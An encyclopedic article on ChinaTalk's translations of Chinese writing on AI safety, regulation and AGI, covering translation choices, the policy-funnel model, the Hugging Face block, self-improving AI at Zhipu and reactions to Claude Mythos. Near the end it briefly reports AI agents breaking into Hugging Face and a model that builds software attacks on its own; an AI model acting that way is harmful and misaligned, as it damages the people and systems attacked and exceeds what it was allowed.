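# ChinaTalk's translations of Chinese writing on AI safety and governance

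## What ChinaTalk translates, and its early coverage of Chinese AI rules (to 2024)

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast about China, technology and American policy. Among other things, it translates and explains what people in China publish about the dangers they see in artificial intelligence (AI) and the rules they want for it. The texts come from officials, state newspapers, professors, company founders and anonymous forum users. Most policymakers in Washington or Brussels cannot read Chinese, so their picture of Chinese thinking about AI depends on which texts are translated and how the translator words them.

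Jordan Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk. He has a master's degree from Peking University and worked for the Rhodium Group, a research firm, and the hedge fund Bridgewater. The podcast began in 2017 and was for a time called ChinaEconTalk. ChinaTalk also ran a newsletter, which it described in an early notice as translating Chinese media articles on "tech, business, and political economy". By November 2026 ChinaTalk was calling itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and listed a staff of five. One of them, Irene Zhang, who grew up between Beijing and Vancouver and studied Chinese politics at Stanford, writes about AI in China. ChinaTalk's past grant funders include Anthropic, an American AI company that it also covers.

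### How a translation is made

In an article from early September 2026, ChinaTalk said its writers draft and edit articles without large language models. They do use a model to translate the passages they want to quote, then change the wording where they disagree with it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 translated most of the passages in that article. For one essay from state media, the writers instead started from a translation that Bill Bishop had made with help from ChatGPT and published in Sinocism, his newsletter on China.

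The second step is the weak point. When a Chinese word has two meanings, a model picks one and writes a fluent English sentence that doesn't show there was a choice. A writer will notice only by checking the original with the other meaning in mind. A translation borrowed from another newsletter includes that newsletter's choices too. An excerpt from a long essay may be translated accurately, word for word, and still misrepresent the essay.

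ChinaTalk's posts from 2023 and 2024 have no comparable note on method, and some of their English is too literal. In ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, from March 2023, a computer scientist describes artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) as a field in which countries are "vying for layout". The Chinese was presumably 布局, literally "layout", which in political writing means taking up positions early. People make mistakes too. The September 2026 article calls the founder of the security company Qihoo 360 "Zhou Hongwei", although the characters printed next to the name, 周鸿祎, read Zhou Hongyi. ChinaTalk often prints the Chinese for names and key phrases, so readers who know the language can check the translation. A reply under the same article thanks a reader for a "good catch on the translation" and promises an edit.

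ChinaTalk is less open about how it chooses texts than Interpret: China, a translation library run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that has also given ChinaTalk a grant. CSIS publishes its selection criteria. Its staff consider who wrote and published a document, how widely others cite it, whether it gives the official line or a new argument that could affect policy, whether it shows the range of a debate, and whether its authors meant it as a signal. They also warn that translation "often requires subjective judgments". ChinaTalk's description of itself lists no such criteria. Its writers seem to follow the news when choosing texts, and they usually say who an author is and how close that person is to power. This helps readers judge how much weight a text might carry, but not whether it is typical.

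### Safety or security

The hardest word to translate in this field is 安全 (anquan), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists use "AI safety" mostly for preventing systems from doing harm by accident or escaping human control, including harm as severe as human extinction. They use "security" for protecting against attackers or protecting the state. A Chinese document on AI 安全 may therefore concern hackers, chatbots that say politically forbidden things, or machines that nobody can switch off.

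In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Matt Sheehan (2024), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, explained how he translates the Chinese word that can mean either "safety" or "security". He picks one when the context makes the meaning clear and otherwise writes "safety/security". For instance, Chinese leaders had said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though to English speakers the phrase sounds like concern about runaway machines.

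His main example is a sentence in the Communist Party's policy programme of July 2024, the decision of the Third Plenum. In the Party's official English version, China will institute "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". To work out what kind of 安全 this meant, Sheehan looked at the sentence's context. It appeared in a subsection on public security that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while concerns about AI-generated content appeared elsewhere in the document. He concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but that it was unclear which ones. Later commentary was mixed. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international norms, while an opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

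The China Media Project disputed this reading in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), objecting that Western researchers, including Sheehan, had come to see Chinese and Western views of AI safety as converging when they differ fundamentally. The objection has force against arguments that rest only on the English word "safety", but less against the argument from the Third Plenum, because the Plenum's sentence appears next to mentions of food poisoning and epidemics whichever English word one uses.

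The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2021 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, and six colleagues published a paper on AGI whose English title speaks of "Security Risks". As the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows, the paper is about uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and systems slipping out of control, which English-speaking researchers would file under safety. Someone searching for Chinese work on "AI safety" could easily miss it. (In September 2026 ChinaTalk and Sinocism chose different words for 安全 in the same state media essay.)

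### How the rules get made

Sheehan was also ChinaTalk's main guide to Chinese AI regulation in its early coverage. He first discussed the subject there in *AI's Regulatory Future in the US, China, and EU* (2023), a 20 February episode with Hadrien Pouget, a Carnegie colleague who follows European rules. The newsletter published a two-part transcript that March, with the end of each part behind a paywall.

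In the second part of *TikTok Live Show + AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Sheehan contrasts how the European Union and China were regulating AI. The EU was writing one law for all of AI, while China was regulating one application at a time, first the algorithms that recommend news and videos, then "deep synthesis", its term for machine-made images, sound and text. Both Chinese regulations require companies to enter their algorithms in a government registry, but it was hard for outsiders to know whether this meant handing over all their code and data or merely filling in a form with general statements of good intent. Sheehan and a co-author, Sharon Du, found the manual that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, had written for companies, which included screenshots of the actual questions. Companies had to list every public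 and private dataset they used, declare whether the algorithm drew on biometric data such as faces, and complete a 安全 self-assessment, which Sheehan had not yet managed to obtain.

He compared the result to "model cards", short disclosure sheets American researchers had proposed for AI systems, except that Chinese companies disclose to the state and hardly at all to the public. He also saw a precedent in social media, where regulators had first learned from the companies how the platforms worked and then used that knowledge to control them.

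Sheehan returned to ChinaTalk on 29 August 2023 for *How China Regulates AI* (2023), an episode on how the public, companies and scholars influence the rules. The episode was based on his paper from the month before, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). He traced each term and requirement in finished regulations back to the people who had proposed it, and from this built a four-layer model, the "policy funnel".

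At the top is a change in the world that leads to new rules. For the rules on recommendation algorithms, the change was the success of ByteDance's news apps. Their feeds had taken the choice of headlines away from the Party, and a backlash began in 2017. For the rules on generative AI, the change was ChatGPT.

The second layer is the ideology of the Party and its leader, Xi Jinping, which determines what counts as a problem and which solutions nobody may propose. Sheehan found little sign that Xi decided the AI rules himself, although many foreigners assume he decides everything. State media did not describe him as directing the rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of his known interventions.

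The next stage is what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", where scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. Academics and reporters had documented how delivery apps pushed their riders to rush dangerously, and the 2021 regulation included protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfakes", a word that had become politically toxic, and the regulators adopted Tencent's term.

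In the last layer, the bureaucracy turns ideas into law. The CAC brings an issue to the Party's Central Committee. Once the Committee approves, the CAC writes a draft, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries, and publishes it for comment. It then invites those ministries to co-sign the final text, which gives them a stake in enforcing it. Sheehan stresses that proposals move back and forth between the layers rather than strictly from top to bottom.

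The generative AI rules tested Sheehan's model. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required both training data and chatbot output to be "true and accurate", which no developer knew how to guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft in public, and the version released three months later was much less restrictive. This fits the model, but it doesn't show whose objections persuaded the CAC, or whether fear of falling behind the United States would have led it to loosen the rules anyway. Another of Sheehan's expectations has held up less well. In 2023, after the government announced that it would begin preparing a draft of a comprehensive national AI law, he thought such a law was likely in the years ahead. In October 2026, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, was still reporting on experts' drafts.

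### What the delegates proposed

ChinaTalk's most substantial translations from these years belong to Sheehan's third layer. Each March, some of China's company founders and professors go to Beijing for the Two Sessions, the joint annual meetings of the legislature and a political advisory body. They have little power there but can submit proposals. ChinaTalk translated Chinese press reports on the AI proposals in 2023 and 2024.

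The 2023 selection, made just over three months after ChatGPT's release, is mostly about catching up. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for AGI in Beijing, compared AGI to the atomic bomb and wanted a state effort on the scale of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Liu Qingfeng of the voice-recognition company iFlytek asked for public computing power and for models that run on Chinese hardware. The dangers raised are mainly crime and legal problems. Qi Xiangdong, who heads a cybersecurity firm, warned that people who cannot program could become hackers. Kou Gang, a professor, worried about leaked data and copyright, and asked for legal red lines. Lian Yuming, a legal expert, told people not to worry about AI replacing them. "No mention of AI safety in their plans," one reader commented, "which is quite worrisome." The comment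 is fair if safety means loss of control, but it applies only to what ChinaTalk selected, and ChinaTalk did not explain how it made the selection.

A year later, Nancy Yu found in *Two Sessions on AI* that most delegates now thought of AGI as a distant goal and wanted AI in factories instead. Liu, the exception, still called AGI a "must-win" in the rivalry with the United States, and estimated that his company's model would reach the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, within six months. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that a "battle among hundreds of models" was scattering China's scarce computing power. A delegate from state television feared that models trained on Western text would erase Chinese culture, and cited ChatGPT's inability to tell two forms of classical poetry apart.

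Yu also reported a warning about more than hacking, from Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360. He divided the risks of AI into "technical security", "content security" and "human security", the last arising from very capable AI and doubts about whether people could control it. Yu introduced this as a warning of an existential threat to humanity, but "existential" is her word. The passage she translated mentions controllability, not extinction. Her choice of "security" for 安全 also affects how Zhou comes across. The Chinese presumably allows either "human security", which suggests policing, or "the safety of humanity", which would have made him sound closer to Western scientists who fear losing control of AI.

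The full proposals are not public, so Yu relied on what delegates told Chinese reporters, and she noted that delegates' statements are not the same as government action. She also pointed out that Zhou, who was urging the state to work with security software companies, sells security software himself.

### Open research and the blocking of Hugging Face

The other half of the February 2023 conversation was about research. *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) printed Sheehan's case against cutting American ties with Chinese AI scientists. The United States and China write almost five times as many AI papers together as any other pair of countries. Around 2017, American officials had noticed both this collaboration and China's rise, and had concluded that the collaboration explained the rise. Sheehan disagreed, arguing that ending joint work would not end Chinese access to the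 research, because computer scientists post their results online, often before any review, and a competent team anywhere with data and computing power can reproduce them. Schneider doubted that this openness would last once the results were worth billions, and quoted the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory complaining of "freeloaders".

Neither of them considered that China might block access itself. On 18 October 2023, ChinaTalk published a report by an anonymous contributor, L-Squared, in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*. Hugging Face is an American website where developers share AI models and datasets. L-Squared wrote that people in China had been unable to open the site without a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around censorship, since at least 12 September.

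Most of the evidence came from a thread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, where a user first reported trouble on 8 May. The most popular answer was by a Beijing engineer writing as Johnson7788, who posted near-daily updates for almost four weeks on his attempts to get the blocked site restored. He ran network tests, wrote to the company, sent pleading emails and telephoned government offices, each of which referred him to another. When he asked the national government's service chatbot which department was responsible, it replied that the question was too profound. He concluded that China had done this to itself, and called it "self-castration". His answer had a thousand upvotes when it was also blocked in mid-October.

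Other outlets supported the central fact. Two days later, the news site Semafor published *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023), in which a company spokesperson said there was little to be done "against government regulations for now". The Zhihu thread had gone by then, and Matsakis quoted from ChinaTalk's translation of it. Rest of World (2024) later reported measurements from GFWeb, an academic system for tracking Chinese censorship, which suggest that the first block began on 7 May 2023, one day before the complaint on Zhihu.

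L-Squared thought the site was most likely blocked because it gives access to models that do not comply with the generative AI rules, which took effect on 15 August. Another motive might have been to push developers towards Chinese platforms. Both explanations are inferences, and the first does not explain a block in May, before the rules took effect, unless officials were acting on the draft or on older controls over online speech.

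L-Squared described the harm more precisely. A search for Llama, Meta's open model, which many developers were then building on, gave about 200 results on the Chinese code-sharing site Gitee and over 9,000 on Hugging Face. Alibaba's alternative had about 1,000 models, compared with more than 200,000 on Hugging Face, and rival companies were reluctant to contribute to it. Businesses and universities mostly had legal VPNs. Companies making chatbots for the public would be worse off, because draft requirements barred them from training on anything blocked in China. Beginners would also be worse off, because they had just read about a programmer losing three years' salary for using a VPN. L-Squared concluded that the authorities, when forced to choose, were putting control of information ahead of a flourishing AI industry.

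One of the translated commenters went further and predicted that China would "inevitably be behind". This was too pessimistic, at least for open models. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, to investigate the attack.

### What other translators covered

ChinaTalk appears to have translated no statements by Chinese scientists about catastrophic risks from AI in 2023 and 2024, so anyone who relied on it alone would have missed much of what they were saying. In May 2023, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, after a meeting in England, Chinese and Western scientists jointly declared that AI "may pose an existential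 risk to humanity in the coming decades"; Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* covered the declaration. Both statements circulated in English anyway, but others did not. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

Concordia AI did the most to fill the gap. It published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed the report to other guests. Concordia AI says it then briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and CSIS. Its staff explained the work in a May 2024 episode of a Carnegie Council podcast, *The State of AI Safety in China*. ChinaTalk seems to have published no post or episode with them in the same period.

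Think-tank papers appeared in Interpret: China. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, for example, includes a commentary on a white paper about generative AI from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Sheehan had singled out as especially influential. The main concerns in the white paper are online information and network security.

The most detailed legal text of the period also reached English readers by another route. In August 2023 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law, and Concordia AI organised the translation for DigiChina, a project at Stanford University. Under DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a new National AI Office would keep a "Negative List" of risky products. Developing or offering a listed product would require a permit, and applicants would need,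 among other things, a Chinese citizen in charge, a system of human supervision and an emergency plan. The Office would normally have 45 days to decide. Article 4 requires that people always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 5 deals with 安全, and the translators headed it "Safety/Security Principles".

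## 2025 to early 2026: is China trying to build AGI?

Many American arguments for building AI faster and regulating it less depend on the claim that China is racing to build AGI. If it is, an American company that slows down to make its models safe only lets a rival get there first. Transformer reported in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that technology executives and investors have pushed this claim hard. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen cited the danger of a Chinese victory in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. If China isn't racing, the United States has much less to lose by being cautious, and American haste might even start the race.

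In spring 2025 ChinaTalk published an anonymous essay that asks, "Is China racing to develop AGI?" It is a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is trying to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. A footnote defines "AGI-pilled" strictly, as believing that AI will probably surpass people at essentially all relevant cognitive work within years rather than decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment. A government can spend heavily on AI without meeting that definition.

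### The Believer and the Skeptic

The two start with policymakers. The Believer cites the government's 2017 plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for developing 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping, wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong".

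The Skeptic replies that little followed from such language. The industry ministry made AGI a funding area, but listed it alongside the Metaverse and humanoid robots, and wanted data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had AGI policies too, but their details concerned healthcare, city management and self-driving cars. Regulators also made Baidu wait months to offer its chatbot to the public. The Believer answers that Chinese thinkers have warned of existential risk from AGI, and that nobody fears a technology they don't believe in. That is a fair point about the scientists who signed such warnings, but it is weak evidence of what ministers believe.

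The Believer quotes people from several leading labs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), said his company was researching superintelligence. The Skeptic counters that Baidu's Robin Li said nobody yet knew how to reach AGI, and that the start-up 01.AI had backed away from building its own foundation models. The essay had asked whether the labs thought AGI was imminent as well as feasible, but Yang's ten years is the only timeframe the Believer offers.

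The Skeptic wins the argument about money, mostly by comparing Chinese and American figures. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year, but that money was also meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. The backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba's record investment in computing came to $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, compared with $300 billion for OpenAI.

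The two disagree about why China had no clusters of 100,000 chips. The Believer blames American export controls. The Skeptic says China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among small and often underused sites because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together. An outsider would see much the same thing either way. The author insists that the essay is about intent, not capability, but the funding gap is one of the main reasons for its verdict, and a country can race to build AGI on a small budget.

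The last question is whether DeepSeek changed things. Within weeks of its breakthrough in early 2025, Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Allen Zhu, an investor who had called AGI advocates "delusional", now said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". The Skeptic notes that hardware makers got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that an earlier premier had courted Alibaba's Jack Ma years before the state cracked down on Ma's company. After Liang's meeting with Li, the government still wrote about applications in its annual work report, under the "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy.

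The author judges that the Skeptic wins the debate, especially on government policy. There was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The author also objects to treating "China" as a single actor, since some founders dreamed of AGI while officials wanted practical results and investors wavered. This conclusion applied to early 2025, and the author writes that it might change if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and talking differently in public.

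Readers elsewhere mostly took up the conclusion. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a user looking for recent material on the subject quoted it at length as the closest thing they had found. Another user calculated that Huawei's chips, if combined in one system, could in principle match the computing power of a leading American AI company in late 2026. This supports the Skeptic's view that China had enough chips. On the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, a study of Chinese reactions to the American forecast *AI 2027* cited the Skeptic's win and repeated the warning that it was a snapshot. The forecasters expected China to start taking AGI seriously by mid-2026. The study suggested watching the censors, who would probably block such forecasts more consistently if leaders came to see AGI as a national security matter.

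### AGI or general-purpose AI

The argument about policymakers depends heavily on how one translates 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", but 通用 can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the translator has to choose, as with 安全.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, contains the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径. If this means "explore paths to developing AGI", China's main planning document includes a tentative goal of building machines that match people. But the clause can also be translated as "explore ways of developing general-purpose AI", in which case officials may only want more versatile successors to today's chatbots.

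A LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, assumed the first meaning. A commenter objected that the term had appeared in Chinese plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was probably the better translation. The post's author later argued that, under either translation, the clause commits more resources than the 2017 document did, because the Party usually ties the promotion of provincial leaders to the goals of a five-year plan.

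Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also prefers "AGI" in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), a guest post for ChinaTalk. Qian points out that the plan's next sentence promotes 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", as if these were something else. This makes "AGI" more likely but not certain, because officials might want general-purpose models now and a broader general-purpose AI later.

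The Skeptic's best textual evidence was a *People's Daily* article that explained the Politburo's 2023 statement by contrasting "general-purpose" with "specialized" AI. In *Does China care about AGI?* (High Capacity newsletter, 2026), Kyle Chan credited ChinaTalk with this point, agreed with it and printed the key passage in Chinese and English. The passage supports the Skeptic less than either ChinaTalk or Chan suggests. It equated "general-purpose" AI with 强人工智能, "strong AI", and described a system that generalises as people do and solves unfamiliar tasks creatively, which is close to what English speakers mean by AGI. But the article also placed the technology in its "early stages", so the Skeptic may be right that officials did not expect it soon.

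Specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have disagreed about what the Chinese term means. CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* uses "general purpose AI" because, according to a translator's note, Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. This may be true of most writers, but it fits Zhu poorly, since he wants researchers to model human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, told Mercy Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

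How the term is translated can determine whether China appears to be trying to build AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, translates it as "AGI" almost throughout and presents AGI as a top priority of the Party. Some of the evidence it cites is about other things. One ministry meeting discussed general-purpose large models, and the AI+ programme, as Chan observes, doesn't refer directly to AGI.

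Chan looks instead at Beijing's actions, which don't look like a sprint towards AGI. A sprinting government would import every American chip it could, take over private data centres and keep its best models secret, but in February 2026 Beijing was limiting chip imports to protect its own manufacturers, leaving data centres with the companies and promoting open models. Chan also distinguishes wanting AGI from racing for it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued in January 2026 that once someone has proved that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, and people who believe that have less reason to fear coming second.

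### The word without the work, and the work without the word

*Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, an earlier guest post by Qian, examined "Way to AGI", a Chinese online guide that had attracted over 2 million visitors since April 2023. Only two of its hundreds of documents were about AGI as such, both by the same author, who wrote mostly about business trends. The wiki recommended 129 foreign sources, and Qian, who had Claude do a first analysis and checked some of it, counted three that focused explicitly on AGI. Volunteers had stopped updating a handbook of the world's AI laws, while advice on building and selling simple chatbots flourished, along with paid courses costing up to 5,000 yuan. Qian concluded that to these hobbyists, "AGI" meant the glamour of Silicon Valley and the hope of quick money.

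The 2026 post covers scientists and leading companies. American labs mostly expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successor. Qian found many Chinese researchers describing a slower loop that runs through the physical world. A model learns from images and sound as well as text and builds a "world model", which predicts what an action will do. It then acts through a robot, and the results become training data for the next round. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described such a loop, and Alibaba's Wu Yongming argued that static data could never complete it. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a similar view of AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025, but Beijing itself was "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Qian suggests that scarce computing power helped make the physical loop attractive, since this approach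 favours a country with many factories and too few advanced chips.

Some Chinese labs were doing much the same as the Americans under other names. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that fed records of its own work back into training and had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax said that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned RSI, and automating coding is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI. The post's subtitle is "Without looking like it", but Qian doesn't accuse the labs of hiding anything.

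The two posts conflict less than they seem to, because one describes hobbyists who only talk about AGI and the other describes labs that work on it without using the term. Counting mentions of "AGI" is therefore a poor guide to what people are building. But Qian's picture of the companies did change. In 2025 Qian called Zhipu the only Chinese start-up besides DeepSeek that openly claimed an interest in AGI, and in 2026 criticised Western observers for overlooking a growing number of others. The later post also relies on executives' talk about AGI, which the earlier one had given readers reason to distrust. Qian concedes that Zhang was speaking just before Zhipu's stock market listing, but thinks that founders, professors and state scientists would not all describe a similar design for publicity. They might still describe similar designs, though, if robots suited both China's industry and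 its official policy.

One ChinaTalk reader commented that AGI was mostly a buzzword in China, and that few employees of the companies that talked about it had any notion of what it meant. The reply, apparently from Qian, accepted that most staff probably didn't see their work that way, but doubted that employees of American AI companies outside a few frontier labs were any different. In both countries, a few people at the top have the ambition to build AGI. Another reader objected that shared enthusiasm for robots and world models did not amount to a national plan, and that nobody yet knew whether AGI needed a body.

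### Self-improvement in the open

In 2026 Chinese lab leaders began to talk openly about self-improving AI. In January ChinaTalk published *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translation of the talks from AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. Lin Junyang of Alibaba predicted there that "AI training AI" would become a reality (Caixin Global, *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits*, 2026). In March MiniMax said its new model did 30% to 50% of the work in some research settings (CnTechPost, *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities*, 2026). The same month Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, told an audience that included major policymakers that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026).

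Zhipu went furthest. In September Tang announced that "the smallest loop" of self-improvement already existed, though full RSI was still far off. According to Phoenix News (凤凰网) in *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), the company's AI agents had spent two weeks speeding up the software that runs its GLM-5.3-Flash model and had roughly tripled its output. The agents got stuck because they couldn't tell why performance had dropped, and seldom because they couldn't write the code. Engineers therefore gave them quick tests that showed whether a calculation was right, where the time was going and which option ran faster. One agent found a software lock delaying data transfers and cut the resulting overhead from over 30% to under 1%. People still set the goals and reviewed every risky change.

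These developments contradict much of what the Skeptic said about labs and money. Zhipu's market value passed a trillion Hong Kong dollars in June 2026, according to 36Kr's (36氪) *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). In September the company raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% of it for RSI. Its model ran on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The Skeptic had said nobody in China was building clusters that large, but the comparison was with American clusters for developing new models, and this cluster served users.

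Chen Yifan (陈伊凡, 2026), in *95后清华助理教授让AI自我进化，不到半年融资4亿*, reported that some people in the industry also see the new term, "RSI", as a buzzword, an old idea with a label that appeals to investors. Zhipu's claims can be at least partly checked, since one of its agents' fixes is now in a public code library. In November, Tang called RSI a critical pathway to AGI and warned of new risks to human oversight, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that Chinese companies were becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expected human-level AI but not superintelligence far beyond it. Wu is an exception, since he told an Alibaba audience in 2025 that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself.

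The Skeptic's case about the government has held up better. The Five-Year Plan mentions only exploring, and even the Party journal *Qiushi* warned about an "intelligence explosion" in November 2026. However, government funds from Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai joined private investors in putting nearly 400 million yuan into the RSI start-up that Chen profiled, which was less than six months old.

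## April to August 2026: Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos and the choices facing Beijing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and build working attacks on them by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version to about a dozen organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their systems first.

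No Chinese company was on the list. ChinaTalk first translated reactions to this from the Chinese technology press, and from May discussed what Beijing would do once a Chinese company built a similar model.

### Five texts from the technology press

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* presents five Chinese texts from just after the announcement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the translations, including the Chinese writers' opinions of Anthropic.

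The text most favourable to Anthropic is a pseudonymous opinion piece in GeekPark (极客公园), an outlet about entrepreneurship. The author said the company was in some trouble, with an outage on the day of the announcement and a recent leak of over 500,000 lines of its code, but defended its decision to withhold Mythos. The author argued that describing the danger would push others to strengthen their defences, while releasing the model might set off a chain of disasters, but added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged this correctly.

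Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary for company founders, was much gloomier. Its article argued that a company whose model can find security flaws everywhere might earn more from "collecting protection money" than from selling its best models to everyone at a modest price, as people had come to assume AI companies always would. The company would choose whom to protect by payment and shared values. Weaker labs could then no longer "distill" the best models, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers, and would struggle even to learn how the best models worked. The article therefore called it an illusion that others would soon catch up. ChinaTalk says the piece "doesn't mention China outright", but the passage ChinaTalk translated refers to "other companies (especially Chinese ones)".

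Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心), a well-known technology influencer's account, read the announcement as a business plan. It argued that Anthropic had added a tier above its existing models, and that safety was both a real concern for the company and a reason to charge more. The account said Mythos cost 67% more than Opus 4.6, but this was based on an outdated Opus price. Mythos actually cost five times as much, which ChinaTalk did not point out.

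The consumer technology outlet X.PIN (差评) interviewed an anonymous security researcher, "Wen'an", about what Mythos meant for ordinary people. Wen'an joked that half the people in the field should jump into a river, then said that nobody's Alipay balance was at risk yet. Wen'an explained that a serious attack used to need experts and months of work, but might soon need only someone who could send an AI a few voice messages. Wen'an therefore thought it sensible to let large companies test their defences first.

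China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC objected to Glasswing itself. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software that Mythos had found flaws in. Glasswing members would learn of the flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese firms would have to find them on their own and would stay exposed for longer.

ChinaTalk summed up the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem". That may well describe the technology press, but the selection includes nothing by officials, state newspapers or AI safety scientists. The article's readers were more suspicious, and several thought Anthropic was spreading fear to sell shares. Another ChinaTalk reader questioned what a figure of 76.6 million views for Claude content on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, measured, writing that most of this content was coding tutorials and tips for getting around Anthropic's block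 on China, and had little to do with safety. The reader gave no evidence for this breakdown, but ChinaTalk says Chinese programmers are fans of Anthropic's coding tool.

Another reader reported that Chinese security companies saw their exclusion from Glasswing as a business opportunity. Qihoo 360 acted on such an opportunity in June by launching what it called "China's version of Mythos" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*).

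A larger sample supports ChinaTalk's impression that the coverage was not hostile. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, collected 61 mainland sources on four Western essays about superintelligence, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The fellow found the Chinese summaries urgent and credible. 85% of them took no position on the essay, which shows an absence of hostility more than agreement. Total readership for the most popular essays was probably over a million, far less than 76.6 million, which is consistent with the reader's objection.

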